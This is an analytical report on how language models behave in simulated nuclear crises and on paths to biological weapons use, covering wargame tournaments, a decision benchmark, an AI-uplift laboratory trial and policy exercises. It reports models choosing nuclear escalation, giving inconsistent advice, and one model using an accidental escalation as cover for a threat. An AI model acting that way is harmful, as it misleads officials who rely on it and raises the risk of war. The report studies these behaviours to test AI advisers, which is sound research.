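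A rate per game can also look alarming when the rate per decision is modest. Six of the 30 options are at 450 or above, so if two players picked at random for 11 turns, the average length of a game with a deadline, there would be a better than 99% chance that at least one of them reached that level. The models picked these options in between 4% and 11% of about 650 actions, compared with 20% for a random player. The range is wide because Payne counts only the 28 such actions that had a following turn, and the final turns of the 21 games could add up to 42 more.

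No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest choice was a return to the positions held before the crisis, which the models made 45 times, about 7% of the time. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming, and suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate. The scoring is a simpler explanation. A concession loses territory unless the opponent concedes at least as much, and it can't lead to a settlement because the game has none. Real governments concede partly because they hope to get something in return.

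Nuclear action rarely made the opponent back down. After an action at 450 or above, the opponent de-escalated on the next turn 18% of the time according to the paper's main text, and in 4 of 28 cases (14%) according to its appendix. Payne's essay *Shall we play a game?* (2026) gives 25%, but in the paper that is the rate for all nuclear-level actions, including signals.

### Deadlines

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, when the side with more territory won. The results reversed. (The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.)

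| Model | Open-ended: won–lost | Deadline: won–lost | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. Without a deadline, its highest action in a typical game was 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward), and it reached 450 in one of six games. With a deadline, its typical maximum was 900, and it reached 450 in all eight games. In one of those games, it was behind on the last turn, wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", ordered a tactical strike and won.

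GPT-5.2's opponents did not predict the change in its behaviour. In a game about the survival of a regime, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat on turn 18 but launched only a conventional assault. On turn 19, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of threatening more than it carried out and forecast another conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes. An AI adviser or human analyst that predicts a rival's actions from its record in calmer times could make the same mistake.

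Payne attributes the reversal to the deadlines but acknowledges that he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios they came in. The scenarios also differed in other ways that look just as important. In one, each side was told that its opponent was about to launch and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Another included the statement that when the alternative is national annihilation, "all options must be considered". The open-ended scenarios included warnings about losing allies and prestige, but nothing in them suggested nuclear weapons as the answer. Payne's explanation is supported by early rounds he mentions of the first-strike scenario, played without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back. Playing every scenario both with and without the deadline would settle the question.

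Whether a deadline alone can change a language model's behavior matters for nuclear warning, where there is always a deadline. If it can, a ministry that tests its software without a time limit will learn little about how the software behaves with eight minutes left.

### Escalation that the game added

Some of the escalation in these games came from simulated accidents rather than the models' choices. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, the game raised the action by one to three steps with a probability of 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. Only the affected side learned that this was an accident. Accidents occurred 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games.

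All-out nuclear war (1000 on the game's scale) occurred three times. Only Gemini chose it, once, on the fourth turn of the first-strike scenario. The other two were accidents in which the game raised GPT-5.2's choice to 1000. GPT-5.2 had chosen 950 (a final warning) in one game and 725 (a campaign of tactical strikes) in the other. The table's 14% for GPT-5.2 would therefore be 0% if we counted only what it chose.

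The paper doesn't make this correction lower on the escalation ladder, where a nuclear threat (350) is only one step below a tactical strike (450). Some of the recorded nuclear uses may therefore be accidents too. Payne has put the full results online, and someone should use them to recount the nuclear uses.

The models never told their opponents that an escalation had been accidental, although the prompts invited them to consider doing so, and the opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. Claude wrote that one of its own accidents gave it cover for a nuclear threat it wanted to make anyway. A channel for reporting AI incidents, like the one the United States and China have announced, helps only if the government that had the accident prefers explaining it to using it for advantage.

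### Games that ended peacefully

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) expected similar results but did not get them at first. They work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Their AI players ran two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-running border dispute. The players set their own aims and could describe any move instead of choosing from a list.

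In the first version of the game, the two states held nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the states again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, Red had an explicit objective to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson suspect that escalation depends more on the goals a game sets than on the models' disposition, but they ran each version only a few times and claim no more than that. Suppose they ran the second and third versions three times each, and all three games with the objective went nuclear while none of the others did. Even if the objective made no difference, the three nuclear games would all be the ones with the objective one time in 20.

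### Why the models escalate

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) attribute models' escalation to the text they are trained on. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a war or accept a defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, but they express their doubts in private, so those doubts are missing from the training text. A model trained on this text would treat escalation as normal behavior for states.

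This is plausible, but training text alone can't explain why the models behave so differently. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 were presumably all trained on Kahn and Schelling. Yet when GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, while two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on turn 4 and their game ended on turn 7.

Payne thinks part of the difference comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters liked. He suggests that this gave GPT-5.2 a strong but not unlimited preference for restraint, which a looming defeat could overcome. Panda and Reddie say he hypothesized that this training makes models prone to escalate, which is close to the opposite of what he wrote. Nobody outside OpenAI can check Payne's hypothesis, because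 the company does not publish the details of its training.

The language of the prompt also seems to matter. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models play a country with nuclear weapons against one without them. They all get the same history of earlier rounds, and only the language varies when they choose. Some of them recommend a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. The goals and available actions can't explain this difference, since they are the same in both languages. The difference would fit Panda and Reddie's account if Japanese writing about nuclear weapons is more averse to their use, as one would expect.

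The evidence that goals affect the models' behaviour comes from League and Dawson's third version, and Payne's game is at least consistent with it. Payne never told the models in general terms what to maximise, but he did tell them in his scenarios what they stood to lose, and in one he stated explicitly that the side with more territory would take everything. In the Arctic game Wolfe describes, the penalty for escalation may likewise have kept ChatGPT from making nuclear threats.

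The menu could affect the model's choices because it offers a nuclear strike on every turn. A third of the options on Payne's ladder involve nuclear weapons. A model that writes its own moves has to introduce the idea of a nuclear strike itself, and it can also propose a ceasefire with conditions, which a menu of single steps is unlikely to include.

### A comparison that would separate the causes

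League and Dawson propose an experiment with one scenario and one fixed version of a model. Researchers would vary whether the players set their own goals or receive them, and whether they choose moves freely or from a menu. Each explanation, in its simple form, predicts a different pattern of nuclear use across the four combinations.

| Main cause | Own goals, free moves | Own goals, menu | Assigned goal, free moves | Assigned goal, menu |
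|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | High | High | High | High |
| Assigned goals | Low | Low | High | High |
| Fixed menu | Low | High | Low | High |

Existing work hints at the results for three of these cells. When players had free moves, League and Dawson found little escalation if players chose their own goals and a lot if they were assigned one. Payne's tournament, which roughly fits the last column (a menu of moves and an assigned goal), also found a lot. Taken at face value, these results suggest that assigned goals cause the escalation, but no study covers the remaining cell, a menu with no assigned goal. The researchers also used different scenarios, and League and Dawson do not say which models they used, so a proper experiment would have to run all four cells.

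An experiment with four conditions would not be expensive. It would need about 80 games per condition, or 320 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in nuclear use from 20% to 40% of games. League and Dawson likewise estimate a few hundred runs.

Their design should also include a peaceful assigned goal, such as keeping the border quiet for a year, because Red's objective in the third version was both assigned and aggressive. If the peaceful goal produces little escalation, then the content of the goal matters rather than the fact that it was assigned, which few people would find surprising. The scoring should also vary, so that some games reward the more forceful side, as Payne's did, and others allow a negotiated settlement. Researchers should switch off random accidents or report them separately, and count chosen actions per decision as well as per game.

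Training text could still play a role even if experiments clearly showed that a model's goals drive escalation. A model told to settle a dispute on its own terms may choose nuclear weapons over making a better offer because of the text it was trained on. To test this, researchers could take a model with publicly available weights, train one copy further on accounts of de-escalation and wars that ended in compromise, train another on an equal amount of unrelated text, and give both the same aggressive goal. If Panda and Reddie are right, the first copy should use nuclear weapons less often.

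### Asking the same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gives up the back-and-forth of a game to collect a large number of answers. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and the company Scale AI wrote 151 short scenarios. Of these, 76 concern escalation, and 25 each concern arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. They turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the decision-maker represents and adding sentences that raise the pressure. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time, for a total of 380,560 answers.

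The escalation scenarios offer five choices: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23% (Zhipu's GLM) of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Each model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never chose it.

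Much of the gap between that result and Payne's 95% arises because Payne's figure counts games rather than individual choices. If each choice carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used in 36% of two-player games lasting 11 turns. The rest of the gap could come from the back-and-forth of a crisis, from Payne's scoring, or from the different models, since five of the eight did not play in his tournament in any version.

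The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. Modest variation could produce that overall figure, since a model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would give five matching answers on 44% of prompts. But such a model would also give at least four matching answers on 84% of prompts, and the real figure was 67%, so on some prompts the answers were close to evenly split. On 24% of the escalation prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so two officers who asked the same model the same question could get very different advice.

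The choice of country had a larger effect than the added pressure. On average across the models, the share of nuclear options was 31% when the model advised North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. The added sentences, which said that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, raised the share significantly for three models, by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT and GLM. Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences between countries a bias, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use and advice to its leaders might reasonably reflect that. The models may still have learned a caricature of North Korea, which could mislead a planner who uses one to imagine its next move.

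Claude was among the least forceful models in escalation but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. A ministry that screened AI advisers only for their behaviour in crises could therefore choose one that advises against the arms control agreements that prevent crises.

The benchmark has no human answers or correct answers to compare the models' answers with. It also leaves out much of what diplomats do, such as consulting allies or asking for more information. When the researchers reran a sample with "none of the above" added, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, usually to combine options or attach conditions. In arms control they chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation every time. The fixed list of options therefore distorts some answers, although the coders could match most of the alternatives to an option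 on the list.

### What the runs are good for

Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide data only on models, not on how people would fight a nuclear war. Human players bring professional habits and fears to a game, and can explain afterwards what they were thinking. Panda and Reddie would rather have models write scenarios, help human players think through an opponent's replies, and sort the notes after a game. League and Dawson accept most of this but think models should also be studied as players, because people and software will probably make future decisions together. Payne makes the same case in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), saying that models already advise the people who plan strategy, even though nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos.

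Other researchers see these simulations as a way to study strategy itself. Payne thinks that models could play thousands of games to probe deterrence and alliances, provided that researchers first establish where the models reason like people and where they don't. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay describes running a model hundreds of times through a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider war in 2035. He wants to map possible paths, not predict which one will happen. In his runs, a side first used nuclear weapons when it was about to lose the war in the region, well before its own survival was at risk. The strikes were usually limited, and stalemate was more common than victory.

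Keay reports that his human exercises and his own analysis led to similar conclusions. This is weaker support than it seems, because he had given the model a collection of doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames. If the people in his exercises had learned from the same material, the agreement may only show that the model absorbed it. Running the simulation more times would make the results more precise but would not remove the bias that every run shares.

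Models may also recite history when they appear to be reasoning. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. This is a serious weakness for scenario analysis, which needs to find paths that differ from what happened. Analysts could still have models generate many routes to nuclear use, ignore how often each route appears, and check by hand whether any includes a decision point they had missed. A bad suggestion would then waste a few hours of an analyst's time, which is less harmful than a bad probability ending up in a war plan.

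Matlin and co-authors would also use such simulations to test AI advisers but not to inform plans. This seems the best use for now, because such a test only has to show how the adviser behaves. Nobody can say how often a nuclear threat is the correct choice, but some failures are clear anyway. For example, a recommendation should not change because someone repeated the question or reordered the options. A ministry could rerun these checks before installing each update. It could also run the same crisis with and without a deadline, and with peaceful and aggressive instructions, to find out how small a change moves the adviser from restraint to recommending a nuclear strike.

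The ministry would have to test the finished product. Jensen and colleagues point out that a system's instructions, documents and tools can make it behave differently from the underlying model. GPT-5.2's record in Payne's game is weak evidence of how a contractor's planning tool would behave if it were built on GPT-5.2 and loaded with a country's own war plans. Because those plans are secret, outside researchers can't run the test, so the armed forces would have to do it themselves or give an inspector access.

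## Paths to the use of biological weapons

In the Pentagon's Proud Prophet game, NATO needed four days to trace the biological attack on Bonn. Real cases have taken much longer to trace. In April 1979 bacteria escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and no Russian leader admitted until 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

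A state that uses a biological weapon will usually have made several decisions over many years, so it has more chances to stop than in a nuclear crisis, which can depend on one decision that a leader makes within minutes. Other governments have fewer chances to stop it, because they may not know about the programme and, after an outbreak, may be unable to tell whether it was an attack.

### A state's decisions

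| Decision | What makes the dangerous choice likelier | Hard to reverse? | Signpost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an offensive programme, or limit research to defence | Belief that a rival has one; institutes that depend on the work | Not at first, but secrecy and careers make it harder | Old weapons plants converted, or closed to visitors |
| Trust a rival's defensive work, or treat it as cover for weapons | Secret sites; past cheating | No, but suspicion on one side feeds suspicion on the other | Public accusations; offers or refusals of visits |
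| Produce weapons and issue them to military units | War, or fear of it; no nuclear weapons to rely on | Partly: a state can destroy its stocks, but may be unable to prove it | Few that outsiders can see |
| Use them | Fear of defeat; belief that nobody will trace the attack | **Yes:** nobody can recall a disease that spreads | The outbreak itself |
| Respond to an outbreak of unclear origin | High tension; pressure to blame someone | **Yes**, if the response is an attack | Whether governments share samples and data |

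A government that mistakes a rival's vaccine research for a weapons programme has a reason to start its own programme, which would confirm the rival's fears. The mistake is easy to make because scientists have to handle dangerous microbes to develop vaccines against them. AI makes the two harder to tell apart, since software that predicts how a virus behaves is useful for both vaccine and weapons research.

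Most known biological weapons programmes never led to an attack. Iraq filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents before the 1991 Gulf War but never used them. Japan is the only state known to have used such weapons on a large scale in modern times, against Chinese towns in the 1930s and 1940s.

The main restraint that nuclear powers have accepted on AI is a promise to keep a human in control. It would do little here, because people would make all five decisions even without such a promise. AI creates danger through what it enables a state's scientists to do and what it leads rival states to suspect.

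### The American renunciation

By 1969 the United States had run an offensive biological weapons programme for more than 25 years, with laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland and a production plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas. Nixon's government began reviewing it that spring. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the ability to retaliate in kind. Other officials argued that the weapons were unreliable, that nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack, and that cheap biological weapons would mainly help countries weaker than the United States.

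On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research to defence. Three months later he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The Army had destroyed its stocks by 1973, and cancer researchers took over part of Fort Detrick.

The US biological weapons programme had a budget, permanent sites and the support of senior officers, and Nixon still ended it within a few years. He was pressing ahead with MIRVs in the same months, so a general preference for disarmament does not fully explain his decision. Biological weapons were easier to give up because few war plans depended on them and the United States could rely on its more powerful nuclear weapons instead. A state without nuclear weapons might decide differently.

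Even Nixon couldn't be sure that his own government had obeyed his order to destroy its biological and toxin weapons. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that CIA officers had defied it by keeping a small stock of toxin. A later president could also have reversed the decision, since American scientists still knew how to make the weapons.

### The Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It permits work on dangerous microbes for protective or other peaceful purposes, so whether a laboratory's work is legal can depend on its purpose. The Soviet Union opposed on-site inspections, and Western governments accepted a treaty without them partly because they thought biological weapons had little military value.

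The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. It set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug maker, and by the late 1980s the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. Western intelligence agencies suspected the programme existed, especially after the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, but learned its scale only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

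Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat manager who later moved to the United States, wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited American sites in December 1991. This is only one man's account, but it suggests that inspections can help a state prove it has ended its weapons program, a use people tend to overlook, as well as catch a state that cheats. Without inspections, Nixon's renunciation earned the United States less trust than it deserved.

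President Yeltsin ordered the programme to end in April 1992. That September, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, before foreigners had inspected the main Russian military laboratories. The United States still says that Russia has an offensive programme, and Russia denies it. If the United States is right, this is stronger evidence of lock-in than anything known about Perimeter, because the programme survived an order to end it from a leader with the authority to do so. But a later leader could also have restarted it, which would be a new decision rather than lock-in.

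The American and Soviet cases suggest that it is easier for a state to dismantle a biological weapons programme than to convince others that it has done so. Signing a treaty did not make it harder for the Soviet Union to keep its programme, because nobody could check whether it was complying.

### Where talks on verification stand

The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties but still no inspectors. Negotiations on a binding protocol began in the 1990s and collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspections would miss determined cheats while exposing defence work and company secrets. Supporters replied that even imperfect inspections would make a large secret programme harder to run. The Soviet programme supports this argument, since it employed tens of thousands of people, whose work would have been hard to disguise from inspectors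 who could ask to see buildings.

In 2022 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) set up a working group on strengthening it, with verification as one of seven topics. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by an independent observer, covers the meeting of 17–21 August. By the end of the meeting, the parties had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft text.

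The figure overstates how close a working system of inspections is. Any state can withdraw its consent to a paragraph if the whole report fails. The text on verification would set up another working group rather than an inspectorate, and delegates were still negotiating what that group would discuss. The United States raised questions about the words "legally binding". Eleven months earlier, President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that his administration would pioneer an AI system to verify the convention.

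Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the draft at earlier sessions, and any one state can block the draft because the group works by consensus. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), export controls were among the most contested issues. Some states want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others insist on the right to refuse sales that could help a weapons programme.

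The group will hold its last session from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, and will report to a review conference in 2027. The chair has warned that some decisions might otherwise have to wait until the following one, in 2032. In August, an Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference told delegates that "the whole process risks imploding" without an agreement.

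States continue to accuse one another of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, with no accepted way to settle the disputes. On 9 April 2026 Dmitri Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, said that a network of more than 300 laboratories linked to the United States and NATO was violating the convention and using AI to speed up the development of pathogens. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026) notes that he gave no documentary evidence. Russia has also proposed in Geneva that states declare their military laboratories abroad. This could be sensible even if the accusation is false, since secrecy about defensive work is much of what makes such claims persuasive.

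### An outbreak of unclear origin

Unlike most incoming missiles, a virus leaves no track showing where it came from, and even its genome may not reveal its source. American intelligence agencies agreed that nobody had developed the COVID-19 virus as a weapon, but years later they still disagreed about whether it had spread from an animal or a laboratory.

Under these conditions, a government's existing beliefs about its rivals can matter more than the evidence. Suppose laboratory tests reveal a feature that is 20 times as likely in an attack as in a natural outbreak. A government that had put the chance of an attack at 1% would be correct to raise it to 17%, and should look for more evidence. A government that distrusts its neighbour and had started at 20% would be equally correct to raise it to 83%, which some leaders would consider enough to act on.

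AI could help by comparing genomes quickly and detecting outbreaks earlier. It could also make matters worse if officials treat a program's estimate that a virus is "probably engineered" as proof of an attack, because the estimate does not show who engineered the virus or whether they released it on purpose. The Sverdlovsk outbreak, for example, came from a weapons plant but was an accident.

The slower pace of a biological crisis gives governments time they would not have in a nuclear one. A leader who suspects a biological attack can wait for a second laboratory to confirm it without losing the ability to retaliate. The pressure to act comes from the public, as deaths rise and people demand to know who is to blame.

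### A shorter path for groups and individuals

A terrorist group has to decide that it wants mass casualties, acquire a weapon and release it. Unlike a state, it doesn't have to interpret a rival's programme or equip armed forces. Deterrence may not work against people who don't expect to survive or don't care whether they do. Most of the decisions that could help prevent an attack are therefore made by others, such as suppliers who check their customers, employers who notice odd behaviour, and companies that control access to biological software.

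The difficulty of developing biological weapons has so far stopped most terrorist attempts to use them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to kill people with biological agents in the 1990s failed. RAND (2024) attributes the failure to a lack of understanding. Al Qaeda's effort in Afghanistan also did not produce a usable weapon.

A biological attack can also come from inside a state's own defensive programme. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the Army's defensive laboratory at Fort Detrick, but he died before a trial, and the case stayed open until 2010. Expanding defensive research gives more people access to dangerous material, so it carries this risk even if no foreign government mistakes the research for a weapons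 programme.

### What a trial with novices measured

The main worry about AI on this shorter path is that chatbots could replace the expertise such groups have lacked. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in a laboratory with 153 people who had little or no experience of laboratory work (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Everyone could use the internet, and about half, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without some of the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus.

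Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance, but the result is also compatible with AI making success 2.6 times as likely, or only a quarter as likely. Hong and colleagues would have needed about 300 people in each group, four times as many as they had, to have a good chance of detecting even a doubling from 6.6%.

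The smaller measurements suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

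The models did worst where the work required exact technical choices. People with AI asked for materials sooner than people without it, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, ahead of any single model, and the AI users rated the models as less helpful as the weeks went by.

An earlier RAND study found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without language models. The models in both studies are now out of date, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models. The laboratory trial was published six months after it ended, long enough for the companies to release better models. FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026) suggests that policymakers ask whether the evidence they want will arrive before it is too late to change course.

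### Why a state laboratory is different

A state can hire trained virologists, give them years to work and have them check one another's results. Such a team can already do the routine tasks that most of the novices failed. If it succeeds at a task 95% of the time without AI, a perfect assistant could make success at most 1.05 times as likely. AI might still help the team a great deal with research too difficult for novices to attempt, but the trial didn't test that, so it can't show whether AI would help a state less than it helps a novice.

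AI developers have published evidence that is more relevant to state weapons programs. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, published in June 2026, reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, from February 2026, treated that model as having "High" capability in biology, a level that concerns helping people with basic training make known weapons.

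Unlike the trial's measurements, these judgements depend on each company, which defines its own threshold, runs most of the tests and decides what counts as crossing the threshold. The companies also apply some safeguards as a precaution, before they have shown that a model is dangerous. A government with its own models, or with a copy of someone else's, can remove the safeguards.

AI might matter to a state mainly because it reduces the number of people a bioweapons programme needs. If each employee had a 1 in 10,000 chance of defecting within ten years, the chance of at least one defection would be 95% with 30,000 employees and 26% with 3,000. These numbers are invented, but the outside world learned about Biopreparat from people who left it, and a programme that automated much of its work would have fewer people who could do the same.

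Forecasters have estimated a larger effect from AI than the trial found. *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The experts' median estimate for the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people was 0.3% a year. It rose to 1.5% a year if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory problem-solving. Over ten years, those rates amount to about 3% and 14%. With controls on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the estimate fell to 0.4% a year, even with AI that capable.

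Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach that level before 2030, but a test suggested that an OpenAI model had done so by April 2025. Their answers would then imply that the risk has already risen fivefold, but this is probably an overestimate, because Hong and colleagues found that strong scores on written tests did not carry over to laboratory work. The experts were also estimating the risk from everyone, including skilled people whom AI might help more.

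### Exercises with an engineered pandemic

*Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, held with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. Fourteen senior figures from government, industry and research took part, including two from Chinese institutions.

In the first of three stages, dated July 2026, a new virus appears in several cities of a fictional country at once and shows signs of genetic engineering. Four weeks later, investigators trace it to an extremist group with trained virologists. The group had posed as a biotechnology start-up and used AI design tools. By August 2027 the virus has killed 60 million people. The participants, now acting as members of an international commission, have to recommend how to prevent this from happening again.

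The participants found several points at which somebody could interrupt such a group. One they considered crucial was the move from a design on a computer to physical work, when the group has to obtain equipment and materials. They also suggested monitoring supply chains and financial transactions for signs of a plot. Among controls on the software, they preferred managed access, which requires users of the most powerful biological tools to show who they are and why they need them. They were less confident in filters that check what a tool produces, and one participant said current ones "aren't very good".

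None of the 14 participants supported waiting to see how the risk develops, which is not surprising after a scenario with 60 million deaths. They judged the scenario plausible, perhaps partly because of its detail. They also praised the DNA synthesis industry as a model of self-regulation, though two of them came from a company in that industry.

The participants disagreed about how AI would affect states. One thought that governments rarely lack the expertise for biological weapons, so they need AI less. Another expected AI to help terrorists mainly with attacks and governments mainly with defence, through better surveillance and faster vaccines. But faster vaccines could also help a government attack. States have avoided biological weapons partly because a disease can spread back to their own people, and a government that could quickly make a vaccine for its own population would have less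 to fear from using these weapons.

The exercise named the culprit after four weeks, which removed the hardest decision. If investigators had still been unsure in August, governments would have had to decide whether to accuse a rival whose help they needed against the disease. RAND's players faced the same dilemma when they did not know whether China or a rogue AI had attacked them.

Shenk and colleagues at RAND examined state decisions more directly in ten exercises with 119 participants. In their scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, and several states and groups then race to acquire similar weapons. The accident gives them a reason to start programmes because it shows what the technology can do. An earlier simulation by FP Analytics (2024) also used an AI-engineered pathogen, but its participants concentrated on preparing for pandemics.

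Participants disagreed about whether AI makes existing biological threats somewhat worse or changes them completely, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. Their recommendations depended on these judgements and on what they decided would justify escalation. Their highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning, which would help a government detect an outbreak sooner whatever its cause. The government would still have to find out whether a state or group had caused the outbreak or it had arisen naturally.

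## Testing governance choices against many scenarios

Most choices about military AI are harder to recommend than better disease surveillance, because the same choice can help in one future and do harm in another. Software in a nuclear warning centre might expose a false alarm that tired officers would have believed, or it might produce a false alarm that they believe. Robust decision making is a method for choosing when nobody can confidently predict the future. Analysts use it to look for a choice that does acceptably well in many futures, even if it is best in none.

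### How robust decision making works

The method grew out of an argument at RAND about combat simulations. In 1982, as a British task force sailed for the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the war before the ships arrived. Everybody knew which forces each side had, but the modellers declined, saying that their models gave insight rather than predictions. The sceptics wondered what such insight was worth. RAND researchers later found that they could use models that can't predict to test plans, by running a model thousands of times with different assumptions to see which plans would still work if some of those assumptions were wrong.

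A study has five steps, and analysts usually go through them more than once.

1. The parties list their options, the main uncertainties and the results they care about, and analysts build a model that connects them.
2. A computer runs each option through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. Analysts search the results for the conditions in which an option fails to meet its goals.
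4. They work out how likely those conditions would have to be before another option became the better choice.
5. They revise the option, often by adding signposts and an action to take when each one appears, and run it again.

The method starts with the options rather than an agreed forecast, so two officials who disagree about the future may still favor the same option.

An invented example shows how step 3 works. Analysts run an AI warning tool through 10,000 futures and count it as a failure when the tool makes an accidental launch more likely, which happens in 2,000 of them. They find that 2,100 of the futures combine a deadline below 12 minutes with software that merges all the sensor data, and the tool fails in 1,700 of these. The two conditions occur together in 85% of the failures, and the tool fails in 81% of the futures that have both. The ministry can start by requiring separate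 sensor feeds, then run the 10,000 futures again.

In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) demonstrates the method on climate policy by comparing carbon taxes, clean-technology subsidies, both together and neither. The model had 30 uncertain inputs. The researchers kept 1,611 futures that matched economic history from 1950 to 2000 but differed by up to a factor of ten in emissions by mid-century. Combining taxes and subsidies was the robust choice. Analysts could similarly check a model of nuclear warning against history by dropping any assumptions under which an accidental war would almost certainly have happened by now.

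### From munitions to military AI

The best-documented defence application concerns weapons dropped or fired from aircraft. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) tested different mixes of these munitions against many thousands of possible 20-year series of military campaigns, using a fast model to assign weapons to targets in each campaign. The study found a mix that performed well across a wide range of futures, but its success also depended on the rules for restocking after each campaign, which determine what a force has for later wars. For software, the counterpart is the rule for updates. If a ministry tests a warning program thoroughly before buying it but then accepts monthly updates without testing them, it has planned only for the first version.

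The munitions study was a proof of concept, and there is no public sign that the Pentagon changed its purchases because of it. *Air Force Capability Development Planning* (Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues, 2019) later highlighted the same method for the US Air Force. Both studies come from RAND, where the method began, so they are not independent endorsements.

No published study appears to have applied the full method to military AI. New America's *Future Proofing U.S. Nuclear Policy* comes close on the nuclear side, using expert interviews, a scenario exercise and forecasts to examine one weapon, a sea-launched nuclear cruise missile. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) proposes a research agenda, which suggests that this work is at an early stage.

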